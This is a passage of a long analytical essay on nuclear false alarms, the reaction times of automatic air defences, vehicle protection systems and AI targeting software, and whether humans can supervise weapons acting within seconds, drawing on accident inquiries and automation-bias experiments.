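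A larger dispute is over what would have happened if Petrov had reported the warning as genuine. Orlando and the Irregular Warfare Center think Soviet retaliation was almost certain. Relations were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. But Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could decide to use nuclear weapons on data from a single source, and that radars, satellites and intelligence would all have to confirm an attack. Russia had an interest in saying this, but the statement is consistent with Podvig's view, which Blair disputed, that the Soviet Union had no policy of launching on warning. If Podvig is right, Petrov's superiors would have waited for the radars and seen nothing, and Petrov only spared them a false report at a tense time. Whether he prevented a war depends on Soviet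 procedures that are still largely secret.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a large rocket climb and drop its stages, much as a Trident missile from an American submarine would. The Defence Horizon Journal's *AI In The Line Of Fire* lists the episode among historical close calls.

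Petrov's argument about numbers was less reassuring here because, although one missile cannot destroy Russia's nuclear forces, a single warhead exploding high in the atmosphere might blind the radars before a larger attack. Russia's satellites were also of limited help, since they mainly watched the American silo fields and a submarine could fire from the sea nearby. The best evidence was the rocket's path, which took time to track. By most accounts, the operators waited about eight minutes, by which time the track showed the rocket heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

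This alarm went higher up the chain of command than the other four. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase lets a Russian president confer with his commanders and authorise a launch. It is uncertain how close he came to a decision, because there is no public record of his conversation with the commanders, and some Russians suspected him of dramatising the event to look strong during the war in Chechnya. The alarm was avoidable, since Norway had notified Russia of the rocket launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

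### What a second sensor is worth

Some simple arithmetic explains why waiting for another sensor helped so much. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, and new evidence changes them by multiplication:

**new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence**

The strength of an alarm as evidence is how many times more likely it is to occur during an attack than without one. Suppose the odds of an attack on an ordinary day are 1 to 10,000, and a satellite alarm occurs that is 1,000 times more likely during an attack. The odds rise to 1 to 10, so even this strong evidence leaves only about a 9 per cent chance of an attack. An alarm with a label like Thule's "99.9 per cent" can therefore be false more often than not, if the figure measures how well the signal matches a missile without factoring in how rare attacks are.

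Now suppose that an independent radar detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm slightly under 1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. A report from this radar is 100 times more likely if there is a real attack than if there isn't, so odds of 1 to 10 become 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. If the radar reports nothing, which is about 100 times less likely in a real attack, the odds fall to about 1 to 1,000. All these numbers are invented, but they show how much can depend on one more report.

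The odds of an attack before any warning depend on the political situation. The right-hand column below shows the same sensors during a crisis in which those odds are 1 to 100.

| | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 100 |
| After the satellite alarm | 1 to 10 | 10 to 1 |
| The radar confirms it | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| The radar stays silent | about 1 to 1,000 | about 1 to 10 |

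In a crisis, the first alarm alone makes an attack look likely, and the chance is still about 9 per cent if radar detects nothing. This supports an argument by Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Officers who asked where Khrushchev was, or about relations with Moscow, were in effect estimating the first row of the table.

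The multiplication works only if the two sources can fail separately. In 1979 the same false attack appeared at three command centres at once, but all three screens had one source, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the attack was real. The telephone call to the radar sites was much more informative. Radars and satellites rely on different physical principles, so sunlight that fools an infrared sensor should not produce a radar track.

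In the first ten minutes or so after an ICBM launch, a radar that detects nothing is also no evidence against an attack, because a real missile would not yet have climbed into view. A faster computer or a quicker officer can't shorten this wait. Petrov and the Russian radar crews had to wait for physical events, whereas the checks in 1980 took far less time because staff already had the sensor data and only had to compare them with what NORAD was sending.

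### How much credit does human judgement deserve?

Orlando argues for human judgement in "Salvific User Error", an article in the April–May 2026 issue of *Survival*, a journal of strategic studies. As RTVI reports it, he argues that a purely rational approach to nuclear deterrence leads to disaster, and that people have prevented one by using common sense instead of following their instructions. He draws on Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, two founders of deterrence theory, for the idea that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation. He opposes proposals for an AI "dead hand" that would retaliate even if an attack cut off the leadership. Supporters value such a system for its certainty, but Orlando objects that it would also make escalation harder to reverse.

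*Nuclear Weapons and AI* is a statement by IPPNW, an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. It claims more broadly that at several moments protocol would have called for a nuclear strike, or someone had already ordered one, and that people averted catastrophe by refusing to follow through.

There is no good evidence that anyone had ordered a nuclear strike in any of the five false alarms. The Thule radar station corrected its own report before the report reached the president, which is how a warning system should work. In 1980 staff compared displays, telephoned each other and held the prescribed conferences. Petrov is the best example of someone departing from procedure, but it is uncertain how far he departed from it and what would have happened if he had followed it.

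Redundant sensors also helped. A rule forbidding any launch unless satellites and radars both detected an attack would also have prevented a launch in 1979, 1980 and 1983, provided it used the sensors' own data and not NORAD's messages. People were better at noticing faults that nobody had planned for. No designer had written a rule for moonrise or stray 2s, and in 1980 officers could see that the numbers made no sense before they knew why. This seems to me the strongest evidence for Orlando's position, and it doesn't depend on anyone having disobeyed an order.

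People also caused some of the trouble. In 1979, staff tested simulated attacks on NORAD's live computer after the command was refused money for a separate one. The test message designers chose for the system that failed in 1980 looked like an attack warning with the numbers left blank. Officials in Moscow failed to pass on Norway's letter. People can also misjudge under pressure, as crews of conventional air defences have done when they fired on friendly aircraft. Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, argues that mental shortcuts become especially dangerous in a crisis, when information is incomplete and the stakes distort people's thinking. NTI (2025) warns that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough if technology makes the information that person relies on less trustworthy.

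Brown told Carter at the time that another false alert was possible but that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, had already complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan criticised officials for blaming cheap chips and individual mistakes and avoiding the question of what was wrong with the organisation.

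We can't tell from the historical record how reliable people are, because if a false alarm had led to nuclear war, few historians would have survived to study it. Five successes would be weak evidence even without this problem, since staff who failed in four cases out of ten would still get through five in a row about 8 per cent of the time. Officers also dealt with 147 less famous possible threats in eighteen months without a disaster, which is more encouraging, but most of those were probably much easier to judge.

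These cases cannot show whether staff would mistake a real attack for a false alarm, because no nuclear attack was under way in any of them. Staff who dismissed every warning would have the same record as staff with excellent judgement. Hart and Goldwater saw an "air of confusion" at the command posts after everyone had agreed that the data were false. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of false data, but did not claim to know the answer.

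## How fast do automated weapons and cyber systems act?

The officers who checked the false alarm of June 1980 had several minutes to compare screens and telephone each other. A ship's crew may have 20 seconds between detecting a missile and being hit, and a tank crew can have less than half a second after someone fires a rocket-propelled grenade at them. Armed forces have used automatic defences against both for decades. These follow fixed rules and do not need modern AI. The AI tools they have adopted more recently mostly speed up staff work that used to take hours or days, such as sorting intelligence and proposing targets.

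### How an automatic air defence works

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2000), a report by congressional auditors, divides a ship's defence against cruise missiles into detection, control and engagement. Detection begins when a radar sends pulses and picks up the echoes. A single echo could come from a wave or a flock of birds, so the computer waits for several echoes that line up along a plausible path, or track.

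Waiting for those echoes takes time, and *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) explains how engineers shortened the wait in the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System. A conventional search radar rotates, so several seconds can pass before it detects the same missile again. A fast supersonic missile covers more than three kilometres in four seconds. The system therefore points a second radar, which updates much more often, at any track that looks dangerous.

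Next, the computer tests whether the object is a threat. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists three tests for the Phalanx, a ship's gun. The object must be getting closer, be on a predicted path to hit the ship, and be moving at a speed within limits that the crew can adjust. An airliner passing overhead should fail the second test, and a seagull should fail the third.

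None of these tests identifies the object. Some air defences also send a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but an aircraft that doesn't answer isn't necessarily hostile, and close-in guns like Phalanx rarely have this equipment. Crews reduce the risk of firing on civilian and friendly aircraft by entering their flight paths into the system.

If several objects pass the tests, the computer ranks them. A close-in gun usually engages the most imminent threat first. Israel's Iron Dome, which defends towns against rockets, works out where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. The system then fires with a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on its mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in guns normally have a human on the loop, because these guns are the last line of defence.

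Officers make many of the important decisions before any missile appears. They assign a set of firing rules, called a "doctrine statement", to an area around the ship. An example from Prengaman and colleagues allows automatic fire at unidentified aircraft or missiles flying at 500 knots or more, and authorises two missiles per target. A "sensitive" setting lets the system fire on weaker evidence, which saves time but makes a mistake more likely. The designers set limits on how often such mistakes could happen, and accepted false automatic firings of the gun ten times as often as false missile launches. The actual rates are classified.

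Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first automatic air defence during the Second World War, and according to Boulanin and Verbruggen the operating principle has not changed since. As of 2017, they counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences, 63 of which had more than one type. Scharre and Horowitz counted only 30, probably because Boulanin and Verbruggen included systems that need an operator's approval for each launch. The number has probably not fallen since 2017, because wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have increased demand for air defence.

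Published reaction times are scarcer. Boulanin and Verbruggen, citing a trade website, report that the Rapier missile system took six seconds from detecting a target to launching. Rapier was Britain's main ground-based air-defence missile when they wrote, but Britain has since replaced it. The six seconds exclude the missile's flight time to the target.

### Why a ship can't wait

A missile skimming the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. With heights in metres, a radar can detect it at a distance in kilometres of roughly

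**4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height)**

A radar 15 metres above the water can detect a missile about 25 kilometres away if the missile is flying at a height of 5 metres. At 700 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of sound, the missile arrives 36 seconds later. Prengaman and colleagues use a harder case, in which the missile appears at 10 nautical miles and covers half a nautical mile each second. They write that manual decisions typically take 15 seconds. The table applies the 15-second figure to both missiles and a slower one.

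| Missile | Distance at detection | Speed | Time until impact | Left after a 15-second decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast supersonic | 18.5 km | 926 m/s | 20 s | 5 s |
| Supersonic | 25 km | 700 m/s | 36 s | 21 s |
| Subsonic | 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 s | 68 s |

A crew facing one subsonic missile has more than a minute left, which should be enough for a person to approve the first shot. The argument that nobody has time to approve a shot is therefore much stronger for supersonic missiles, or for several missiles at once. Many anti-ship missiles are subsonic for their whole flight, including seven of the ten that GAO listed in 2000.

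Ships also need time for more than one shot. If each shot has a probability *p* of stopping a missile, and the ship can fire *M* shots at each of *N* missiles, the chance of stopping all of them is

**(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*)^*N***

Suppose each shot works 80 per cent of the time and four missiles are approaching. The ship has a 41 per cent chance of stopping all four with one shot at each, and a 97 per cent chance with three. Prengaman and colleagues conclude that a ship typically needs three attempts per missile, and a crew that spends 15 of its 20 seconds deciding is unlikely to have time for them. The formula assumes that one miss doesn't make another more likely. This is optimistic because bad weather or jamming could spoil every shot. GAO criticised the Navy's own models for assuming perfect weather, equipment and crews.

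The deadline also depends on how high the radar is. If an aircraft carries the radar at 3,000 metres, the same formula gives a detection distance of about 234 kilometres, and a missile travelling at 700 metres per second would take more than five minutes to arrive. Earlier detection is one way to gain the additional reaction time that GAO called the key to defeating future cruise missiles. A navy that cannot keep a radar aircraft overhead has to fire faster to compensate.

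### Less than half a second for a tank

A grenade from the RPG-7, a common rocket-propelled grenade launcher, takes at least 0.4 seconds to travel 100 metres, slightly longer than the third of a second it would take at a steady 300 metres per second. *Soviet RPG-7 Antitank Grenade Launcher* (1976), from the US Army's training command, TRADOC, gives a launch speed of 117 metres per second. A rocket motor ignites after about 11 metres and raises the speed to a maximum of 294. The 0.4-second figure assumes that the grenade reaches full speed the instant the motor ignites.

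A practised person needs about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light appears. That leaves almost no time to recognise a grenade or aim at it, so designers of "active protection systems" for armoured vehicles leave people out of the firing sequence. A radar or heat sensor detects the incoming weapon, a computer works out its path, and a launcher fires a small projectile to destroy or deflect it. Boulanin and Verbruggen found 17 models, all designed to complete this sequence without a person, and seven of them were in use. The crew can still switch the system off.

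An active protection system's reaction time determines how close an attacker can be when he fires and still have the shot stopped. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop an RPG-7 grenade only if it is fired from at least 30 to 100 metres away. This is consistent with TRADOC's speeds, at which a grenade travels 35 metres in 300 milliseconds at its launch speed and 88 metres at its maximum. A system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a grenade fired from within 10 metres. The report describes this system as nearly 100 times faster, but the reaction times it gives differ by a factor of 600.

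Israel provides the best-known combat evidence. In its 2006 war with Hezbollah, anti-tank missiles reportedly hit about 50 Israeli Merkava tanks and penetrated about 20. By the 2014 war in Gaza, Israel had fitted some of its tanks with a protection system called Trophy. One study found no confirmed loss of a tank in that war, which it attributed to heavier armour and Israeli tactics as well as Trophy. The United States had not yet fielded such a system in 2017, but Roque reports in *US Army receives final Trophy APS* that Trophy deliveries for its Abrams tanks began in September 2019.

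The interceptors can injure soldiers or civilians near the vehicle. The Congressional Research Service notes that crews might have to switch the system off in cities or when their own infantry is close. Crews therefore have to decide whether to have the system on, and they can often do so minutes or hours before an attack.

### Drones that steer themselves

Air defences and vehicle protection systems can use simple rules to identify threats because very few harmless objects fly straight at a ship at twice the speed of sound. Rules for recognising a truck under trees are much harder to write. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that automatic target recognition, which dates from the 1970s, quickly became less reliable in cluttered surroundings or bad weather. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, was still experimental in weapons when they wrote in 2017.

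In Ukraine, some small attack drones have "terminal guidance". A pilot flies the drone by video and marks a target, and software then steers it over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. This saves hardly any time, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres whether a pilot or software is steering. The main advantage is that the drone can still hit its target after the pilot loses contact, although the pilot can then no longer call it off.

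Swarms, groups of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves, leave people less time to think about each drone, even though each one flies no faster. If 20 drones cover the last 1.5 kilometres together at 100 kilometres per hour, their supervisor has 54 seconds for all of them, or 2.7 seconds each, and so does a defender who wants to approve every shot at them.

### Software that proposes targets

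In the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, AI appears to have saved the most time in the steps before weapons were fired. US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, then suggests targets and ways to attack them.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, made the broadest official claim about speed. In a video reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he said that AI tools could turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He added that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Cooper didn't name the tools or say which processes he meant, so the claim is hard to test.

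Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations, told the Senate that staff used to need 20 to 30 minutes to give an aircraft's crew top-secret intelligence about threats (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). AI tools now convert it to a lower classification and send it to the cockpit in two to three seconds, which is 400 to 900 times faster. These times cover only the delivery of a warning, not the choice of a target or the time the crew needs to read the message. Conley also said the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft", but gave no number.

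Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues that a system which cuts the time from detecting a target to destroying it "from hours to seconds" makes an adversary obsolete. Karp has a commercial interest in the subject. Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

In a demonstration, 20 people in an Army corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This widely quoted comparison measures staff, so it doesn't mean that each target took a hundredth of the time.

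The number of targets is better documented than the effect of the software. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or one every 86 seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer, gives a total of more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day, or one about every four minutes. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says the campaign reached 13,000 after one month, which would average about 430 a day.

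These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a decision, because many teams worked at once and planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war. The pace also fell after the first day. According to O'Connor, Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. If the software was still in use as the pace fell, its speed can't have been the only influence on the pace.

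Speed could still affect the quality of each decision. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and check that a target was legitimate, but he didn't give a figure. The constraint he described is the induced kind, since no incoming missile forces an officer to approve a planned strike within seconds.

### Attack and defence on computer networks

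Some cyber defences act as fast as any vehicle protection system. A filter that blocks known malicious traffic applies fixed rules in milliseconds, much as Phalanx does to objects in the air. Finding and repairing an unknown flaw takes longer, even for AI. In August 2025, automated systems competed in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in software. They found 54 and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. That is fast by human standards, but users are not protected until they install the repair, which can take days or weeks.

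The speed of attacks is harder to establish. In early 2025 CrowdStrike, a company that sells protection against cyberattacks, reported that criminals in real intrusions in 2024 took 48 minutes on average, and 51 seconds in the fastest case, to spread from the first computer they entered to others on the same network. People carried out these intrusions using automated tools, so the figures do not show how fast AI would act alone.

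Evaluations of AI attackers often use a different measure, the time a skilled person would need for the same task. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested AI models on a simulated attack on a company network that it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. An AI may take more or less time than that to complete the attack, so the estimate does not measure how long defenders would have to respond.

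### Seconds compared with seven minutes

In Blair's timeline, an American president has about seven minutes, or 420 seconds, to decide on a response to an ICBM attack. The table shows 420 seconds divided by each of the other times, so a result above 1 means the president's decision time is longer.

| What is timed | Time | 420 seconds divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| **Flight of the incoming weapon** | | |
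| Grenade, 100 m at a steady 300 m/s | 0.33 s | 1,260 |
| RPG-7 grenade, 100 m with acceleration | at least 0.4 s | up to 1,050 |
| Missile detected at 18.5 km, 926 m/s | 20 s | 21 |
| Missile detected at 25 km, 700 m/s | 36 s | 12 |
| **Reaction of the defence** | | |
| Very fast vehicle protection system | 0.0005 s | 840,000 |
| Rapier, from detection to launch | 6 s | 70 |
| **Staff and software work** | | |
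| Sending intelligence to a cockpit | 2–3 s | 140–210 |
| Average gap between targets struck in Iran | about 4 min | 1.7 |
| Automated repair of a software flaw | 45 min | 0.16 |
| Standard planning cycle for air missions | 72 h | 0.002 |

The nuclear window is about 12 times as long as the ship's 36 seconds and nearly 1,300 times as long as the vehicle's third of a second. In flight time alone, Blair's 27 minutes are 45 times as long as the ship's 36 seconds.

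The shortest time in the table, half a millisecond, is how long a computer and its sensors take to react. Battles last much longer, partly because weapons run out of ammunition. The U.S. Navy lists Phalanx's firing rate as 4,500 rounds a minute and its magazine capacity as 1,550 rounds. The gun can therefore fire for about 21 seconds before sailors must reload it, which takes minutes.

Aircraft and ships also need time to get into position. Suppose staff take six hours to plan a strike and the aircraft take two hours to reach the target. If software cuts the planning to ten seconds, planning becomes 2,160 times faster, but the whole strike becomes only about four times faster, taking just over two hours instead of eight. Instant planning would save only another ten seconds.

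Orders can take longer still. According to CSET, American forces plan their daily air missions on a decades-old 72-hour cycle. CSET thinks AI could shorten it, but the main obstacle is access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and their own spreadsheets.

Political results take the longest. Cooper said US forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days, but O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November, almost nine months after the war began. Feldstein argues that leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for victory.

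The time it takes to move forces and plan an attack gives leaders less protection when opposing forces are already close together with loaded weapons. Two warships in a narrow strait can fire at each other without a 72-hour planning cycle. If both have automatic defences switched on, the first exchange could be over in less than a minute.

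## Can a person supervise a system that acts within seconds?

When two ships can exchange fire in less than a minute, a human on the loop has very little time to correct an automatic defence that makes a mistake. The supervisor has to notice that something has changed, understand what it means, decide whether to intervene and then stop the system, which may keep firing in the meantime.

### How much happens before the stop

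The number of actions a system completes before its supervisor stops it depends on how fast it acts and how long the supervisor takes:

**actions before a stop = rate of action × the supervisor's total delay**

Suppose an air defence system engages a target every 2 seconds and begins to mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. The supervisor takes 4 seconds to notice the error, 5 to understand it, 2 to decide what to do and 1 to press the stop switch, a total of 12 seconds. In that time the system engages 12 ÷ 2 = 6 targets.

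The longest delay a commander can accept is the limit on mistaken engagements divided by their rate. If the limit is one and the rate is 0.5 per second, the supervisor has 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 seconds for all four steps. Drivers taking over from an automated car needed longer than that, on average, just to start steering or braking. The formula slightly overstates the time available, because it leaves out missiles already in flight, which a crew may be unable to recall.

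How quickly a supervisor notices a fault depends on how often the system is wrong. If the system makes one engagement every two seconds and one in ten is wrong, a mistake occurs every 20 seconds on average. A supervisor who suspects a fault only after the third mistake would wait about a minute, and the system would make about 30 engagements in that time, 27 of them correct. Stopping it would also be a harder decision, because a ship under attack may need the next correct engagement to survive.

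### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official inquiry, and the U.S. Navy (2018) released a redacted copy of his report. The U.S. Naval Institute considers the report more authoritative than a congressional inquiry into the attack, because Sharp's team cross-examined everyone involved, while the congressional staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

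The crew had known about the aircraft for about an hour, and Stark's own radar picked it up at 21:01. Two minutes later a petty officer asked to warn it by radio, but the officer in charge of the combat centre told him to wait. At about 21:05 the fighter turned towards the ship from roughly 32 nautical miles away. Nobody noticed until about 21:07, when the officer saw the new course on the radar. The pilot fired the first missile at around the same time. It hit at about 21:09, and the second hit 20 to 30 seconds later.

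The crew therefore had about four minutes between the turn and the first hit, but did not notice the turn for up to half of that time. They spent the rest getting ready and never fired a weapon. Nobody was on duty at the weapons control console, and the officer sent to operate it first had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair. A sailor took about 45 seconds to arm the decoy launchers. In an early Pentagon chronology published by the Los Angeles Times (1987), Stark's fire-control radar locked on to the aircraft about five seconds before the first hit.

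The ship's Phalanx gun stayed in stand-by throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet at 20:50 and was still away. Sharp's inquiry concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. It is less certain that Phalanx alone would have saved the ship. A badly connected wire had made the gun fail a test intermittently, the crew had not fired it since March, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

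### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes comments by General George Crist, a senior commander, who wrote that the ship's captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship detected the airliner. The captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before his decision, but he was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. Crist put the captain's actual time to decide at less than a minute.

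Data recordings showed that the ship's Aegis combat system had accurately tracked the airliner as it climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. But a sailor checking the aircraft's identification signal reported a military code and identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter. He may have picked up the signal of a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment kept searching the area around the airport until someone moved the setting by hand.

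In the last minute or so, another sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own display should have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the display in front of him. The captain decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor's mistake might have come from "scenario fulfillment," in which people who expect an attack can reject information that doesn't fit.

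Senior commanders disagreed about how much the last report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft had left an airfield that the military also used, was heading for the ship and had not answered its warnings.

Extra time did not help the captain. He had approval to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited because the ship had detected no military radar signals from it. The information he received over the next minute or two was worse than what he already had.

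Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. Crowe, however, wrote that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. It had the correct height and course, but people had to work out what the aircraft was.

### The Patriot deaths, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' habit of relying on automated settings made the accidents more likely.

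The first accident, on 23 March, killed the two crew of a British Tornado. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and received no reply from the jet's identification equipment. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The ministry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. On 2 April another battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

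| | Time available | What the system had | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | About 4 min from the fighter's turn to the first hit | An accurate track, with the automatic gun in stand-by | Noticed the turn late and fired nothing |
| Vincennes | 7 min 5 s from detection to decision, less than 1 min of it for the captain's decision | An accurate height and course | Believed a false spoken report |
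| Patriot and the Tornado | About 1 min | A wrong classification | Accepted it and fired |

These accidents don't support a single rule about trusting machines. Switching to automatic earlier might have helped Stark, but the Patriot crews already relied too heavily on automation. Trusting the display more would have helped on Vincennes, while the Patriot crew needed to question theirs. In both shootdowns, one more check might have exposed the mistake. On Vincennes, that check meant reading a number on a console, which takes a few seconds, but the Patriot crew would have had to wait while a possible missile approached their position.

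### Experiments on automation bias

Accident reports can't show how often people follow a machine that is wrong, because investigators rarely study the occasions when someone caught the mistake. Horowitz and Kahn tested this with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail.

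After five practice rounds, participants had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether the adviser was described as having finished extensive testing.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. The predicted rate of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

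But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, and someone with that accuracy has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

Kahn and colleagues counted how often people followed wrong AI advice. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They compared only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent.

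These rates understate the problem, because they also count trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model predicts that 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of civilians would follow it. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's supposed reliability. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it had supposedly finished extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it had not. The supposed testing made almost no difference to the civilians.

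Cadets were no better than civilians at accepting correct advice. They failed to follow it in 44.4 per cent of trials, and civilians in 45.1 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

The cadets' military training may explain why they followed wrong advice less often, but this study can't establish that. It didn't randomly assign people to the training, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets also volunteered for a small amount of course credit. They were students taking a survey, without the fatigue or fear of a crew under attack.

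The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on a wrong suggestion. It did not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no alert, which is a greater danger for someone supervising a weapon that usually works. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A very reliable weapon may therefore leave its supervisor less prepared for its rare failures.

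### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The most disputed claim about hasty approval concerns Israel's use of AI target lists in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Amoroso and colleagues draw on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, whose anonymous military sources said that automation had raised the number of targets "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day". A system called Lavender reportedly marked people as suspected militants. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each of its targets before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

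The same investigations reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to an armed group. If that is true, checking the person's sex would catch hardly any of the errors, because a man marked by mistake would pass that check.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to journalists in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. On their reading, the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept before a strike.

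Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of who checked each target and for how long. The 20 seconds could be one officer's habit, or the length of a final step after others had reviewed the intelligence. The military's statement about its rules doesn't prove that officers followed them during a fast campaign. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the reviewers may have been less rushed than the reports suggest. Even then, commanders could have approved many mistaken targets by setting the required confidence too low.

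If the haste was real, much of it seems to have been a choice. Hill and Gerras, professors at the U.S. Army War College, quote an Israeli intelligence officer as saying that another 36,000 targets were waiting. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve the whole list in 200 hours. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take 12,000 hours, or 30 eight-hour days for a team of 50. Information about a person's location can go out of date much sooner than that, but whether they belong to an armed group usually doesn't change within minutes.

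Amoroso and colleagues add that the way organisations assign blame can discourage reviewers from objecting. An officer who overrides the system may be held personally responsible if the decision turns out badly, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. An officer might therefore approve a doubtful target even with plenty of time to check it.

### The War College argument

Hill and Gerras argue that this kind of approval will become normal in high-intensity war. They write for themselves and not for the College. Their argument has three steps:

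1. More sensors, more autonomous weapons and more complicated networks create a demand for decisions that are both faster and harder.
2. People can't keep up, so decisions pile up in front of them.
3. People improvise to clear the backlog, and their improvisations weaken the control they are supposed to provide.

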